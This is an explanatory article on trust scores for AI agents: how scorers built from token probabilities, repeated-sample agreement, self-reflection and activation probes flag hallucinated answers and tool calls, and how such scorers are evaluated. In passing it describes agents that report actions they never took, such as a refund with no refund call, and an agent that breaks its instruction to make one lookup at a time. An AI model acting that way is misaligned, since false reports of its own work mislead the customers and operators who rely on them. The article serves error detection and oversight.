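# Trust scores and hallucination detection for AI agents

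## What is a trust score for an AI agent, and what should it catch?

A trust score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely an AI agent's output is to be right. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by choosing actions, such as searching an encyclopedia or querying a customer database, and reading the results. The software that produces the score is called a scorer. Agents make mistakes that look like good work, so companies and researchers build scorers that let them hold back low-scoring answers and actions before they do harm.

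*Benchmarking real-time trust scoring across five AI Agent architectures* (Lim and Mueller, 2025) describes an agent that was asked where the music of the German band Die Rhöner Säuwäntzt originated. The agent answered that the band's style, skiffle-blues, came from the Rhön Mountains in Hesse and incorporated local dialects. The band does come from that region and sing in dialect, but skiffle arose in the United States in the first half of the twentieth century. Lim and Mueller write for Cleanlab, whose commercial scorer, Trustworthy Language Model, gave the answer a trust score of 0.325.

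Lim and Mueller's experiment replaced every answer that scored below 0.8 with a fallback such as "I'm not sure", so a user would never have seen the claim about the Rhön. Whoever runs the agent chooses this threshold. The scorer had no access to the benchmark's reference answer, which the experimenters used only for grading. Cleanlab picked this case to illustrate its own product, and one success doesn't show how often the scorer catches wrong answers. The case is still a fair example of what a trust score should catch, because most of the details in the wrong answer are true of the band and a reader in a hurry would accept it. Scores from any method are useful to the extent that they match real success rates (calibration) and rank right outputs above wrong ones (discrimination).

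### Steps, tool calls and trajectories

An AI agent works in a loop, unlike a chatbot that replies once to one question (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop by carrying out the action the model has chosen and feeding the result back to it. Each pass of the loop is a step. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a step into a thought (the model's written reasoning), an action, and an observation (whatever the action returned). The action is often a tool call, a structured request that names a program and fills in its arguments. All the steps of one attempt at a task make up the trajectory. The loop continues until the agent completes the task or reaches a limit (*When Agents Do Not Stop*, 2026). The agents in Lim and Mueller's experiment had a limit of ten steps.

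The Säuwäntzt question comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that typically require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) gave agents three actions for such questions. "Search" returns the first five sentences of an entry, "lookup" returns the next sentence that contains a given string, and "finish" submits an answer. A sound trajectory for the Säuwäntzt question could take three steps: search for the band and read that it plays skiffle, search for skiffle and read where it arose, then finish.

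Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write the loop down as a random process with two kinds of draw:

*A*ᵢ ∼ P(· | *E*ᵢ₋₁, *O*ᵢ₋₁)  and  *O*ᵢ ∼ P(· | *A*ᵢ, *E*ᵢ)

Here *A* is the action, *O* the observation and *E* the state of the environment. The model samples an action given the previous state and the latest observation, and the environment then samples an observation given that action. The state includes the log of the interaction so far, which the model can read in full, and data it can reach only through tools, such as an airline's database. A scorer that examines only the model's own words and probabilities therefore covers the choice of action but misses anything that goes wrong in the environment after a tool call.

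### How an agent's hallucination differs from a false sentence

In research on chatbots, a hallucination is text that conflicts with checkable facts or departs from what the user supplied. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* that the term has to cover more for agents, where the fault may lie in reasoning, tool use, perception, memory or a message to another agent. An agent's hallucination is therefore content or an action that the facts, the tool results or the instructions do not support.

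The clearest errors for a trust score to catch are in tool calls. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes calls to irrelevant or nonexistent tools from calls with made-up arguments, such as a parameter the tool does not define or a value with no basis in the conversation. A false tool call can change a real system as soon as the harness runs it, sometimes irreversibly, while a false sentence in a chat does little damage until someone believes it.

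Stronger models make fewer of these errors but still make them. Qi and colleagues gave models a query and a tool list that always contained one correct tool. Four recent strong models chose a wrong or nonexistent tool in 3.9% to 8.6% of queries. When the researchers replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under a different name, the range rose to 19.6% to 31.4%. A habitual preference for certain tool names seems to explain much of this. In a separate test, six models named a tool ten times per query without seeing a list. The most common name made up 61% to 78% of the answers on average, depending on the model. When the real list conflicted with that name, errors were more frequent if the preference was stronger.

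An agent can also call the right tool and then misreport the result. Lim and Kong (2025), in *Prevent Hallucinated Responses from any AI Agent*, also writing for Cleanlab, give three cases from customer support:

- A travel-advisory tool returned a notice about petty crime in Switzerland, and the agent told the customer that there was a health advisory. The score was 0.72.
- A tool returned an empty description of an airline discount plan, and the agent filled the gap with 5% off all flights. The score was 0.43.
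- A flight record gave the arrival as 3:06, with an offset four hours behind UTC. The agent passed this on as local time, although clocks in Basel would have shown 9:06. The score was 0.37.

Lim and Kong suggest a fallback for any answer that scores below 0.9, which would stop all three answers. A threshold of 0.7 would let the false health advisory reach the customer.

An agent may also report work that it never did, which Lin and colleagues call an execution hallucination. For example, a support agent might write that it has issued a refund when the trajectory contains no refund call. The wording alone doesn't reveal the error, so the scorer or a person has to compare the sentence with the log.

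Some faulty actions contain no false statement. Huang and Mueller (2025), in *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents*, ran Cleanlab's scorer on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a phone company. The scorer gave low scores to an agent that ran the same tool twice, one that sent several order lookups at once when its instructions allowed only one at a time, and one that looked up a fleece jacket for a customer who had asked for a wool overcoat or peacoat.

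Other failures hardly need a score, such as when an agent runs out of steps without giving an answer. Liu and colleagues left such runs out of their hallucination benchmark because they are easy to identify. Failed runs that end in a coherent and plausible result are harder for a trust score to catch.

### Common agent architectures

Agents differ in how they organise the loop. *BOLAA* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a comparison by Salesforce researchers, describes the designs that Lim and Mueller later used to test trust scores. The simplest, which Lim and Mueller call Act, chooses the next action from the instructions and the record so far, without writing out any reasoning. A ReAct agent writes a thought before it acts. The thought is added to the record that the model reads at the next step, and has no effect on the outside world. Standard ReAct prompts include a few worked examples,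 which the zero-shot version leaves out.

PlanAct agents write a complete plan and then carry it out. Because they plan before observing anything, the plan can rest on unchecked assumptions. PlanReAct keeps the plan but adds a thought before each action, which gives the agent a chance to notice that the plan was wrong. In a multi-agent system, several agents share the work. *BOLAA* uses a controller that picks from a pool of specialized agents. On a shopping site, for example, one agent only writes search queries and another only clicks buttons.

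A system's design affects which errors a scorer will encounter. Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories, half from ReAct and half from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing but has no tools. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. Of the ReAct failures, 47% came from bad reasoning, including getting stuck in repetition, and 23% from searches that returned nothing useful. Both methods used PaLM-540B, a model from 2022, so the percentages would be different today. The shift makes sense because an agent that can look up facts has less need to invent them, but it can also search badly.

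### What a score can describe, and when it can arrive

A scorer can grade the final answer, a single step or the whole trajectory. Lim and Mueller graded only final answers, which suits a task whose only output is one sentence about a band. Even in such a task, an agent can reach a correct answer through faulty steps. Yao and colleagues found hallucinated facts or reasoning behind 6% of the correct ReAct answers they examined and 14% of the correct chain-of-thought answers.

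*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) provides notation for both single steps and trajectories. The confidence in step *t* is *c*(*a*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁), a number for the action *a*ₜ given the history *h*ₜ₋₁ before it. The reliability of the trajectory is Pr(*Y* = 1), where *Y* is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. These can differ widely. A tool call may be correct even though an earlier mistake has already ensured that the task will fail, and an agent may recover from a poor call. In customer service, the final message is an especially poor indicator of whether the trajectory succeeded. τ²-bench counts a task as a success only if the agent made the proper tool calls and gave the customer the right information, so an agent can end with an accurate, courteous message and still fail.

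When to score is a separate choice. Huang and Mueller scored each message before any tool ran and before the customer saw anything, so the system could still rewrite the message or pass the case to a person. However, a score computed this early cannot use the result of the action as evidence. A scorer can also estimate during the task whether the agent will eventually succeed, and update that estimate after every step. The estimate can prompt the agent to make a new plan, ask a question or stop.

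A score computed after the task is over can keep a bad answer from the user or help developers use their logs to find weak spots, but it cannot undo a booking. Lin and colleagues call a score at the final step "diagnostically too late" for an agent that has to decide what to do next. That is a good argument for agents that act on databases and accounts, but a much weaker one for the Säuwäntzt agent, whose searches changed nothing and whose error could do no harm until somebody read the answer.

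### Five sources of uncertainty

Lin and colleagues trace an agent's uncertainty to five sources. Two have long been familiar to statisticians: ambiguity or noise in the task (aleatoric uncertainty) and gaps in the model's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). The other three arise because an agent runs in a loop.

- The request may be ambiguous. A customer asks for a flight and does not mention dates, budget or layovers. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent can reduce this uncertainty by asking, and that the danger lies in booking too soon.
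- The model may lack knowledge. If it does not know where skiffle began and does not look it up, it can only guess or decline to answer.
- Tools may be unreliable. Two searches contradict each other, or a database returns last week's prices. The agent may repeat those prices faithfully and still be wrong, and no inspection of the model would reveal the error.
- Errors carry forward. In an example from the AgentHallu benchmark, an agent mislabelled three regions, X, Y and Z, in its first step. The mistake passed into the arguments of a Python call and from there into the final answer. Memory can have the same effect, when an agent stores a doubtful note and later retrieves it without the doubt.
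- Other agents may be wrong. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) describes outputs that look confident on their own terms but depend on contaminated material from an earlier agent. Agreement between agents is weak reassurance if they share a base model, since they may all make the same mistake.

The boundaries between these sources are not sharp. A stale price looks like plain noise to the agent that receives it, yet a second query may clear it up. The distinctions still matter because each source has its own remedy. Lin and colleagues recommend asking the user about an ambiguous request, and searching or handing over when knowledge is missing. They recommend verification or a repeated query when a tool is unreliable, replanning or returning to an earlier step when an error is inherited, and arbitration when claims from other agents are doubtful. A single trust score does not identify the remedy, because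 an agent with a score of 0.4 may need to ask the customer what they meant or to query a faulty flight database again.

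## How is a trust score computed?

The choice of method depends first on what the scorer can access. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can inspect the model's internal values at every word, but a customer of a commercial model may receive only text, or text with a probability for each word. The choice also depends on how much computation is available, because some methods reuse values the model has already computed, while others call the model five or ten more times for each output.

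### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The simplest trust score multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, define the sequence probability of an output with *n* tokens as

SP = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

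where each *p* is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. This product shrinks as the text gets longer. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.98 each score only 0.36. The length-normalised form takes the geometric mean:

LNSP = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)¹ᐟⁿ

The same fifty tokens now score 0.98. Perplexity is 1 divided by LNSP, so it carries the same information, but high values indicate low confidence. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses perplexity as a baseline for tool calls.

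Normalising can hide an error in a tool call, since most of the tokens in a call are brackets, quotation marks and parameter names that the tool's definition largely determines. Suppose thirty-nine of a call's forty tokens are certain and one, part of an order number, has a probability of 0.3. LNSP is then 0.97, while the plain product and the lowest token probability are both 0.3. CVS Health's *Tunable Ensemble for LLM Uncertainty (Advanced)* lists the lowest token probability as a ready-made scorer.

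Entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not write. At one position, take the *K* most likely tokens and scale their probabilities to sum to 1. Then

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ  and  confidence = 1 − *H* / log *K*

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, which gives a confidence of 1, and log *K* when *K* tokens share it equally, which gives a confidence of 0. Bouchard and Chauhan use the top five tokens and average the confidence over all positions.

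Cleanlab's *Quickstart* prints the token probabilities for a real answer. When asked for the capital of France, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a short label and then "The capital of France is Paris.", nine tokens in all. Eight had a probability that rounds to 1. The other, "The", had a probability of 0.996, and nearly all of the remaining 0.004 was on "Paris". This gives an SP of 0.996, an LNSP of 0.9995 and an average entropy confidence of 0.998. The slight uncertainty was about whether to start with a full sentence or just the name, and the answer would have been the same either way. Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about both wording and facts, and in a longer answer the uncertainty about wording can outweigh the uncertainty about facts.

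Scoring an agent also requires choosing which tokens to count, because an agent may write a paragraph of reasoning before a one-line call. Bouchard and Chauhan score only the tokens of the action.

These scores take almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities, but users can't compute the scores without access to those probabilities. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, Chen and Mueller (2023) could compute a likelihood score for one OpenAI model but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose interface did not return probabilities at the time.

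### Agreement among repeated samples

A scorer that receives only text can send the model the same question several times and compare the answers. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, above zero, so a model with several plausible answers will tend to give different ones. The score is the average similarity between the original answer and the new samples.

What counts as similar depends on the task. Exact matching suits numbers and multiple-choice letters, but it would treat "the US" and "America" as a disagreement. Chen and Mueller therefore use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that reads two statements and estimates whether one entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. Bouchard and Chauhan write the resulting score for an answer *y* and *m* samples as

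NCP = 1 − (1/*m*) Σ ½ [contra(*y*, *y*ⱼ) + contra(*y*ⱼ, *y*)]

where contra is the classifier's probability of a contradiction. The formula averages both orders because the classifier's result can depend on which statement comes first.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, sorts the samples by meaning before measuring their spread. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. With P(*c*) as the total probability of the answers in group *c*,

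SE = −Σ P(*c*) log P(*c*)

Suppose we ask a model five times where the Säuwäntzt's music originated, and it answers "the United States", "America", "the US", "the Rhön Mountains" and "the Rhön, in Hesse". If we treat these as five different strings, their entropy is log 5, or 1.61, the highest possible value. If we group them by meaning, they form two groups with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy falls to 0.67. Dividing 0.67 by 1.61 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.58.

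The original method weights the groups by token probabilities, but Chen and Mueller object that many commercial interfaces don't provide them. A simpler variant, used in the example, weights each group by its share of the samples and works with any model.

Semantic entropy describes the question more than the answer, so it would be 0.67 whether the agent replied "America" or "the Rhön Mountains". The non-contradiction score rates one answer, so it would be higher for "America", which more of the samples support. A system that has to decide whether to let an answer through needs a score for that specific answer, such as the non-contradiction score.

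Measuring agreement between samples requires no special access, but five samples cost roughly five times as much as the original answer. They can run in parallel, so they need not take five times as long.

### Asking the model, or a second model

Of the methods that work with text alone, asking the model how sure it is takes the least compute. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which the model reads a question and an answer and writes a number from 0 to 100. Bouchard and Chauhan instead ask the model whether the task succeeded, yes or no, and how likely that guess is to be right. The score is the stated probability after a "yes" and 1 minus it after a "no", so "no, 0.9" becomes 0.1. Either version takes one short extra call. Chen and Mueller dropped the 0–100 scale because the ratings were nearly always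 above 90.

P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies on the model's probabilities and ignores what it writes. The scorer shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records

P(True) = P("True" | question, proposed answer, request for a verdict)

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.7 and "False" 0.3, its most likely reply is "True", which doesn't show the reader its uncertainty. P(True) uses the 0.7 as the score. It requires access to token probabilities and, according to CVS Health's *White-Box Uncertainty Quantification*, one extra generation per prompt.

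For an agent, the question has to include more than the output. A model cannot assess whether a refund call was proper without the company's refund policy and the definitions of the available tools, so Bouchard and Chauhan supply both. They also end the transcript at the agent's last action, so that a later customer message such as "thanks, that worked" cannot reveal the outcome.

A second model, acting as a judge, can answer the same questions. It receives the request, the policy and the proposed action and returns a verdict, which the scorer converts to a number *v* between 0 and 1. If there are *q* verdicts, the score is their average, (1/*q*) Σ *v*ᵢ. Each verdict requires one call, charged at the judge's price. The judge needs no access to the agent's internals and may have information that the agent's model lacks. But the agent's model may also have information that the judge lacks,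 and a weak judge may reject a sound action because it does not recognize the product involved.

A more elaborate form is cross-examination, which Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023 and the survey summarises. One model makes a claim, and an examiner questions it over several turns to bring out contradictions. In the Säuwäntzt case, an examiner might ask what style the band plays and then where that style began. Each round adds model calls, which may make the method too slow for an agent with a customer waiting.

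### Checking claims against retrieved text

An agent that has looked something up leaves behind a text to check against. The scorer splits the answer into separate claims, asks an NLI model or a language model whether the text supports each one, and takes the share that passes:

*G* = supported claims / all claims

A stricter scorer would give the whole answer the score of its worst claim, since one invented figure can mislead a customer.

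This check should catch the agent's error in a Cleanlab tutorial. A customer asked what the insurer GloboSure pays for travel delays. Because of a programming mistake, the tool returned the name and memory address of a software object instead of its contents. The agent still listed four kinds of cover, including meals, lodging and alternative transport. The tool's result supports none of them, so *G* is 0. According to the record that the agent never received, GloboSure pays up to 500 credits after a six-hour delay.

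Retrieved text can support a false claim. In the same tutorial, the tool for looking up the airline's policies returned what reads like a third party's guide to cancelling flights, with its own phone number. An answer could match that guide in every detail and still misstate the airline's rules.

The method needs the tool results and at least one extra model call, or one per claim if the scorer checks claims separately. A tool call has no claims to split, but a scorer can check whether each of its arguments appears in the conversation or follows from earlier results. Cleanlab's code documentation, *Types*, describes criteria that developers can write for the query, the retrieved context, the response or any combination. The software returns the results for these criteria separately from the trust score.

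### Classifiers trained on internal activations

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict errors from these numbers. Yeats and colleagues, most of them at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, apply the idea to tool calls. They record the hidden state **z** at the last token of a call, where the model has already processed the request and the rest of the call, and compute

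*p*(error) = σ(**w** · **z** + *b*)

Here **w** holds one learned weight for each number in the hidden state, *b* is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The trust score is 1 − *p*(error). The paper tested 18 open-weight models on 750 tool-calling problems each and used the benchmark's automatic checker to label each call correct or incorrect. It then fitted a separate probe for every fifth layer, using 70% of the examples.

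A few lines of ordinary code can catch many faulty calls, such as those with malformed syntax, an unknown tool or a missing parameter. The same code would accept order number 4417 in place of 4471, because the wrong value has the right type, or a well-formed call that nobody needed. A probe is most useful for these errors. Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on some types of error and tested them on others. Much of the probes' ability to detect errors carried over, which is encouraging because nobody can list every possible error in advance.

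Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, built a similar detector at Amazon. They read the final layer at the first token of the function name, across all the argument tokens and at the closing bracket, and join the results end to end:

**z** = **h**(name) ‖ average of **h**(arguments) ‖ **h**(closing bracket)

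A small neural network with 512 hidden units then converts **z** into a probability of hallucination. The reported input sizes match the size of one hidden state, not three combined, so the tested version may have compressed the features. Yeats and colleagues found that the signal tends to peak in the middle to late layers, which suggests the final layer may not be the best place to look for it.

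To obtain training labels, Healy and colleagues took conversations with a known correct tool call, removed that call and had the model write its own. They label the new call a hallucination if its function name differs from the original, or if its arguments still differ after the formatting is standardised. They describe the training as unsupervised, but it depends on a dataset of correct calls. This method also labels valid alternatives as errors, so a classifier trained on these labels may learn to flag unusual calls as well as wrong ones.

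Once trained, either detector takes very little compute to run, because it reuses numbers the model computed when it generated the call. Most of the effort goes into collecting labelled calls and training a new classifier for each model. A company that rents a closed model cannot use the method unless the provider runs the classifier or releases the activations.

### The Trustworthy Language Model

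Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) combines agreement and self-assessment. It grew out of BSDetector, a method Chen and Mueller designed for models that return only text. BSDetector has four steps.

1. The model answers the question at temperature 0. This answer, *y*, is the one to be scored.
2. The model answers five more times at temperature 1, with an added instruction to explain its reasoning step by step. The change of prompt makes the samples more varied.
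3. The scorer compares each sample with *y*. It computes *s*ᵢ, the NLI score for the absence of contradiction, and *r*ᵢ, which is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.
4. The model reads its own answer and chooses between "correct", "incorrect" and "I am not sure", worth 1, 0 and 0.5. A second question asks whether it is really sure and offers the same choices.

The agreement score *O* is the average over the five samples of

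*o*ᵢ = 0.8 *s*ᵢ + 0.2 *r*ᵢ

The exact match is there because NLI models can be unreliable on one-word answers. The self-reflection score *S* is the average of the two verdicts. The combined score is

*C* = 0.7 *O* + 0.3 *S*

In the formula, a larger first weight gives self-reflection less influence, although the paper says that this weight should rise with trust in the model's self-reflection. The weights multiply out to 0.56 for non-contradiction, 0.14 for exact match and 0.30 for self-reflection, which are the defaults in CVS Health's implementation. Scoring one answer takes seven extra model calls plus the NLI comparisons, which take much less compute.

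Each part is meant to catch problems the other misses. Agreement should fall when a question is vague or outside the model's knowledge, and self-reflection can catch an answer that the model would give every time but that looks wrong on a second reading.

TLM's method has since changed. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates TLM's public code repository to 17 December 2025. The repository's introduction links to the 2024 conference version of Chen and Mueller's paper, but the settings in Cleanlab's *Config* and list of types differ from the paper's. The settings Cleanlab documents for its hosted service also differ from the paper's.

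| | Chen and Mueller | Hosted TLM | Published code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples for agreement | 5 | 8 by default, 4 on "low", none on "base" | adjustable |
| Default comparison | NLI plus exact match | NLI | "statement", a check for discrepancies |
| Self-reflection | 2 multiple-choice questions | on by default | adjustable number of prompts, described as "LLM-as-judge" |
| Further ingredient | none | none listed | optional score for the prompt itself |
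| Weights in the documentation | 0.7 and 0.3 | none | none |

The published code keeps the basic design of drawing extra samples and having a model reflect on the answer, but its list of similarity measures no longer includes the NLI comparison. The default is now "statement", formerly "discrepancy", which the hosted service's documentation describes as a model-based search for discrepancies. Classification tasks use embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that software can measure how close they are, and structured outputs use word overlap. The documentation doesn't specify how the components are combined, so the paper's weights may not apply to a score from today's TLM.

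An example in Cleanlab's *Advanced Usage* shows that self-reflection can make mistakes. A model was asked for the ISBN of R. F. Kuang's *Katabasis* and gave a number that received a trust score of 0.41. According to the explanation given with the score, the answer is wrong, partly because Kuang doesn't appear to have written such a book. That reason is false, since *Katabasis* is a real novel, published in 2025. The low score may well have been deserved anyway, because models often invent ISBNs. The explanation also says that the score should be close to zero, so other ingredients may have raised it to 0.41.

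TLM can score text from any source, including a different model or a person. But if GPT-4.1-mini produces the samples for another model's answer, their agreement with that answer measures how readily GPT-4.1-mini would give it, rather than how consistent the agent's own model is.

Cleanlab recommends scoring either an agent's final reply or every model output. The hosted service's default setting uses eight samples and at least one reflection, which adds at least nine calls per scored output. Scoring every step of a ten-step task would take at least ninety extra calls. Other settings use fewer calls, but Cleanlab warns that scores from different settings are not directly comparable, so a developer should choose the setting before the threshold.

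### A worked example

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent, "Please move me to the evening flight on Friday." A search has returned two evening flights, 332 and 338. The agent proposes `change_flight(ticket=4471, flight=338)`. Before the harness runs this call, the scorer samples five more outputs from the same history without executing them. The similarity values below are invented, and the weights are Chen and Mueller's.

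| Resampled output | *s* | *r* | *o* = 0.8*s* + 0.2*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| `change_flight(ticket=4471, flight=338)` | 0.98 | 1 | 0.984 |
| `change_flight(flight=338, ticket=4471)` | 0.98 | 1 | 0.984 |
| `change_flight(ticket=4471, flight=332)` | 0.05 | 0 | 0.040 |
| `change_flight(ticket=4471, flight=332)` | 0.05 | 0 | 0.040 |
| A message asking which evening flight the customer wants | 0.60 | 0 | 0.480 |

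The second sample counts as an exact match because the scorer ignores the order of the arguments. The average of the last column gives *O* = 0.506. In the reflection step, the model first judges the call "correct" and then, asked whether it is really sure, answers "I am not sure". That makes *S* = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, and

*C* = 0.7 × 0.506 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.58

A threshold of 0.8, like the one in Lim and Mueller's experiment, would stop the call. The fifth sample contains the best remedy, asking the customer.

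### Why agreement is harder to define for actions

The same samples can produce a combined score of 0.58, 0.69 or 0.79, depending on how the scorer compares two calls. If it compares only tool names, four of the five samples agree with the original. *O* rises to 0.8 and *C* to 0.79, although two of those four would book a different flight. Word overlap works only slightly better. The calls for flights 338 and 332 share four of their six distinct words, which gives a similarity of 0.67. If the message to the customer counts as 0, *O* is 0.67 and *C* is 0.69.

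A scorer can compare two sentences by checking whether both could be true. That check doesn't apply to tool calls, which are commands and so neither true nor false, and NLI models were trained on pairs of statements. A difference of one digit between two calls can matter a great deal, for example by sending a refund to the wrong person. Calls can also look different but have the same effect, as when one gives a date as "12 May 2026" and the other as "2026-05-12". Standardising the format solves the easy cases, but a scorer needs information about the tool to recognise that omitting an optional argument is the same as passing its default value.

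Agents can also reach the same goal by different routes. For example, one sample may look up a customer by email address and another by order number, and both find the right record. Bouchard and Chauhan note that comparing types of action ignores their arguments and may penalise valid alternatives. Ideally, a scorer would test whether two actions leave the database in the same state and give the agent the same information. It can't run both on a live booking system, so it has to rely on rules written for each tool or on a model's judgement. Comparing whole trajectories raises further problems because the samples may receive different observations after the first step.

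Healy and colleagues offer another reason to doubt agreement between samples, which is that a tool call may have only one correct form. This should make comparison easier, since any disagreement then proves that at least one sample is wrong. However, the samples can all agree on the same wrong call.

### Why a repeated mistake scores high

If a model writes a particular call with probability *q*, then on average a share *q* of fresh samples will match it. Exact agreement therefore estimates how likely the model is to write the call, not whether the call is right. Taking fifty samples instead of five makes the estimate more precise, but a wrong call that the model writes often will still score high. The habitual preferences for tool names that Qi and colleagues measured would have this effect, because a name that a model produces most of the time will appear in most samples even when it is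 the wrong tool.

Suppose the agent in the example had opened another passenger's record, and ticket 4471 belongs to that passenger. Every sample starts from the same history, so all five may repeat the wrong ticket number, and *O* would be 1. If the model also misses the error in self-reflection, *C* is 1. If it instead answers "incorrect" to both follow-up questions, *S* is 0, but *C* is still 0.7. Under the paper's weights, *C* is always at least 0.7 when the samples are unanimous, so a rule that blocks scores below 0.7, the example threshold in Cleanlab's tutorial, would let the call through in both cases.

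To try to break the repetition, Chen and Mueller told the model to reason step by step, which worked better than adding made-up context or asking it to adopt a persona. Drawing the samples from a different model may help if the error is specific to the first one. These methods probably won't help when the history is false but plausible, as with the wrong passenger's record. The scorer would need new evidence, such as a second lookup that compares the name on ticket 4471 with the customer's.

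## How is a trust score tested against the truth?

A wrong tool call can get a high trust score if the model writes the same call every time. Researchers can't work out how often that happens from a formula, so they test scorers on tasks with known outcomes. They run the agent, record a trust score for each output, label the output right or wrong, and compare the scores with the labels.

A scorer can be calibrated, so that about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are right, and still fail to discriminate between right and wrong ones. Suppose an agent gets 60% of its answers right and the scorer gives every answer 0.6. As Lin and colleagues note, a constant score equal to the success rate is perfectly calibrated, but it carries no information about which answers are wrong. Any threshold would block every answer or none. A scorer can also discriminate perfectly without being calibrated. If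 it gives every right answer 0.02 and every wrong answer 0.01, a threshold of 0.015 would stop every error, but a user who read the scores as probabilities would throw all the answers away.

In practice, too, scores can improve on one property without improving on the other. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 15 models to rate their own confidence after each task. On one of the benchmarks, GAIA, whose tasks involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, newer models were generally better calibrated than older ones. But they were no better at giving successes higher ratings than failures, and some of the most recent were worse.

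Discrimination matters more for blocking bad outputs, because a developer can use past results to choose a threshold even if the scores are poorly calibrated. Calibration matters when a decision uses the score as a probability, such as when a company weighs the expected cost of a wrong refund against the cost of having a person check it.

### Four measures on ten answers

Suppose an agent has answered ten questions. The six right answers have trust scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.82, 0.65 and 0.40, and the four wrong ones have 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30.

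**AUROC** measures discrimination as the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answers at 0.95 and 0.92 each outscore all four wrong ones, those at 0.85 and 0.82 each outscore three, the one at 0.65 outscores two, and the one at 0.40 outscores one. The right answer therefore scores higher in 17 pairs, so AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

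**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the answers into groups with similar scores and averages the gap between score and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − mean score of group|

If we split the ten answers at 0.8, the upper group has a mean score of 0.888 and an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.088. The lower group has a mean score of 0.51 and an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.11. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.099. The scores are too high in both groups.

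**The Brier score** needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the score *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The average penalty for the ten answers is 0.219, and the one wrong answer scored 0.90 accounts for more than a third of that. If an answer has a true probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty for a score of *c* is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is lowest when *c* = *p*, so a scorer cannot improve its expected result by exaggerating or hedging.

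The Brier score, where lower is better, covers both calibration and discrimination. A decomposition from 1973, which Lin and colleagues describe, starts with the penalty for giving every case a score equal to the success rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It subtracts a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones and adds a penalty for miscalibration. With the same two groups, the reward is 0.040 and the penalty is 0.010, which gives 0.210. Differences between scores within each group account for the remaining 0.009 of the 0.219 Brier score. That total is only slightly better than the 0.24 achieved by knowing just the success rate.

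| Scorer | ECE (two groups at most) | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten scores above | 0.099 | 0.219 | 0.71 |
| A constant 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| The ten scores divided by 10 | 0.530 | 0.514 | 0.71 |

**The risk–coverage curve** shows how coverage and risk change with the threshold. Coverage is the share of answers the system lets through, and risk is the share of those that are wrong.

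| Lowest score let through | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 20% | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.82 | 50% | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.65 | 70% | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| 0.40 | 90% | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 6 | 4 | 40% |

A threshold of 0.8 cuts the wrong answers from four to one, but it also cuts the right ones from six to four. Averaging the risk over all ten levels of coverage gives 0.25, compared with 0.40 for a random order and 0.11 for a perfect one. For agents, the curve leaves out the harm done by stopping halfway through a task. If an agent cancels a customer's old flight and then declines to book the new one, the customer is worse off than if the agent had never started.

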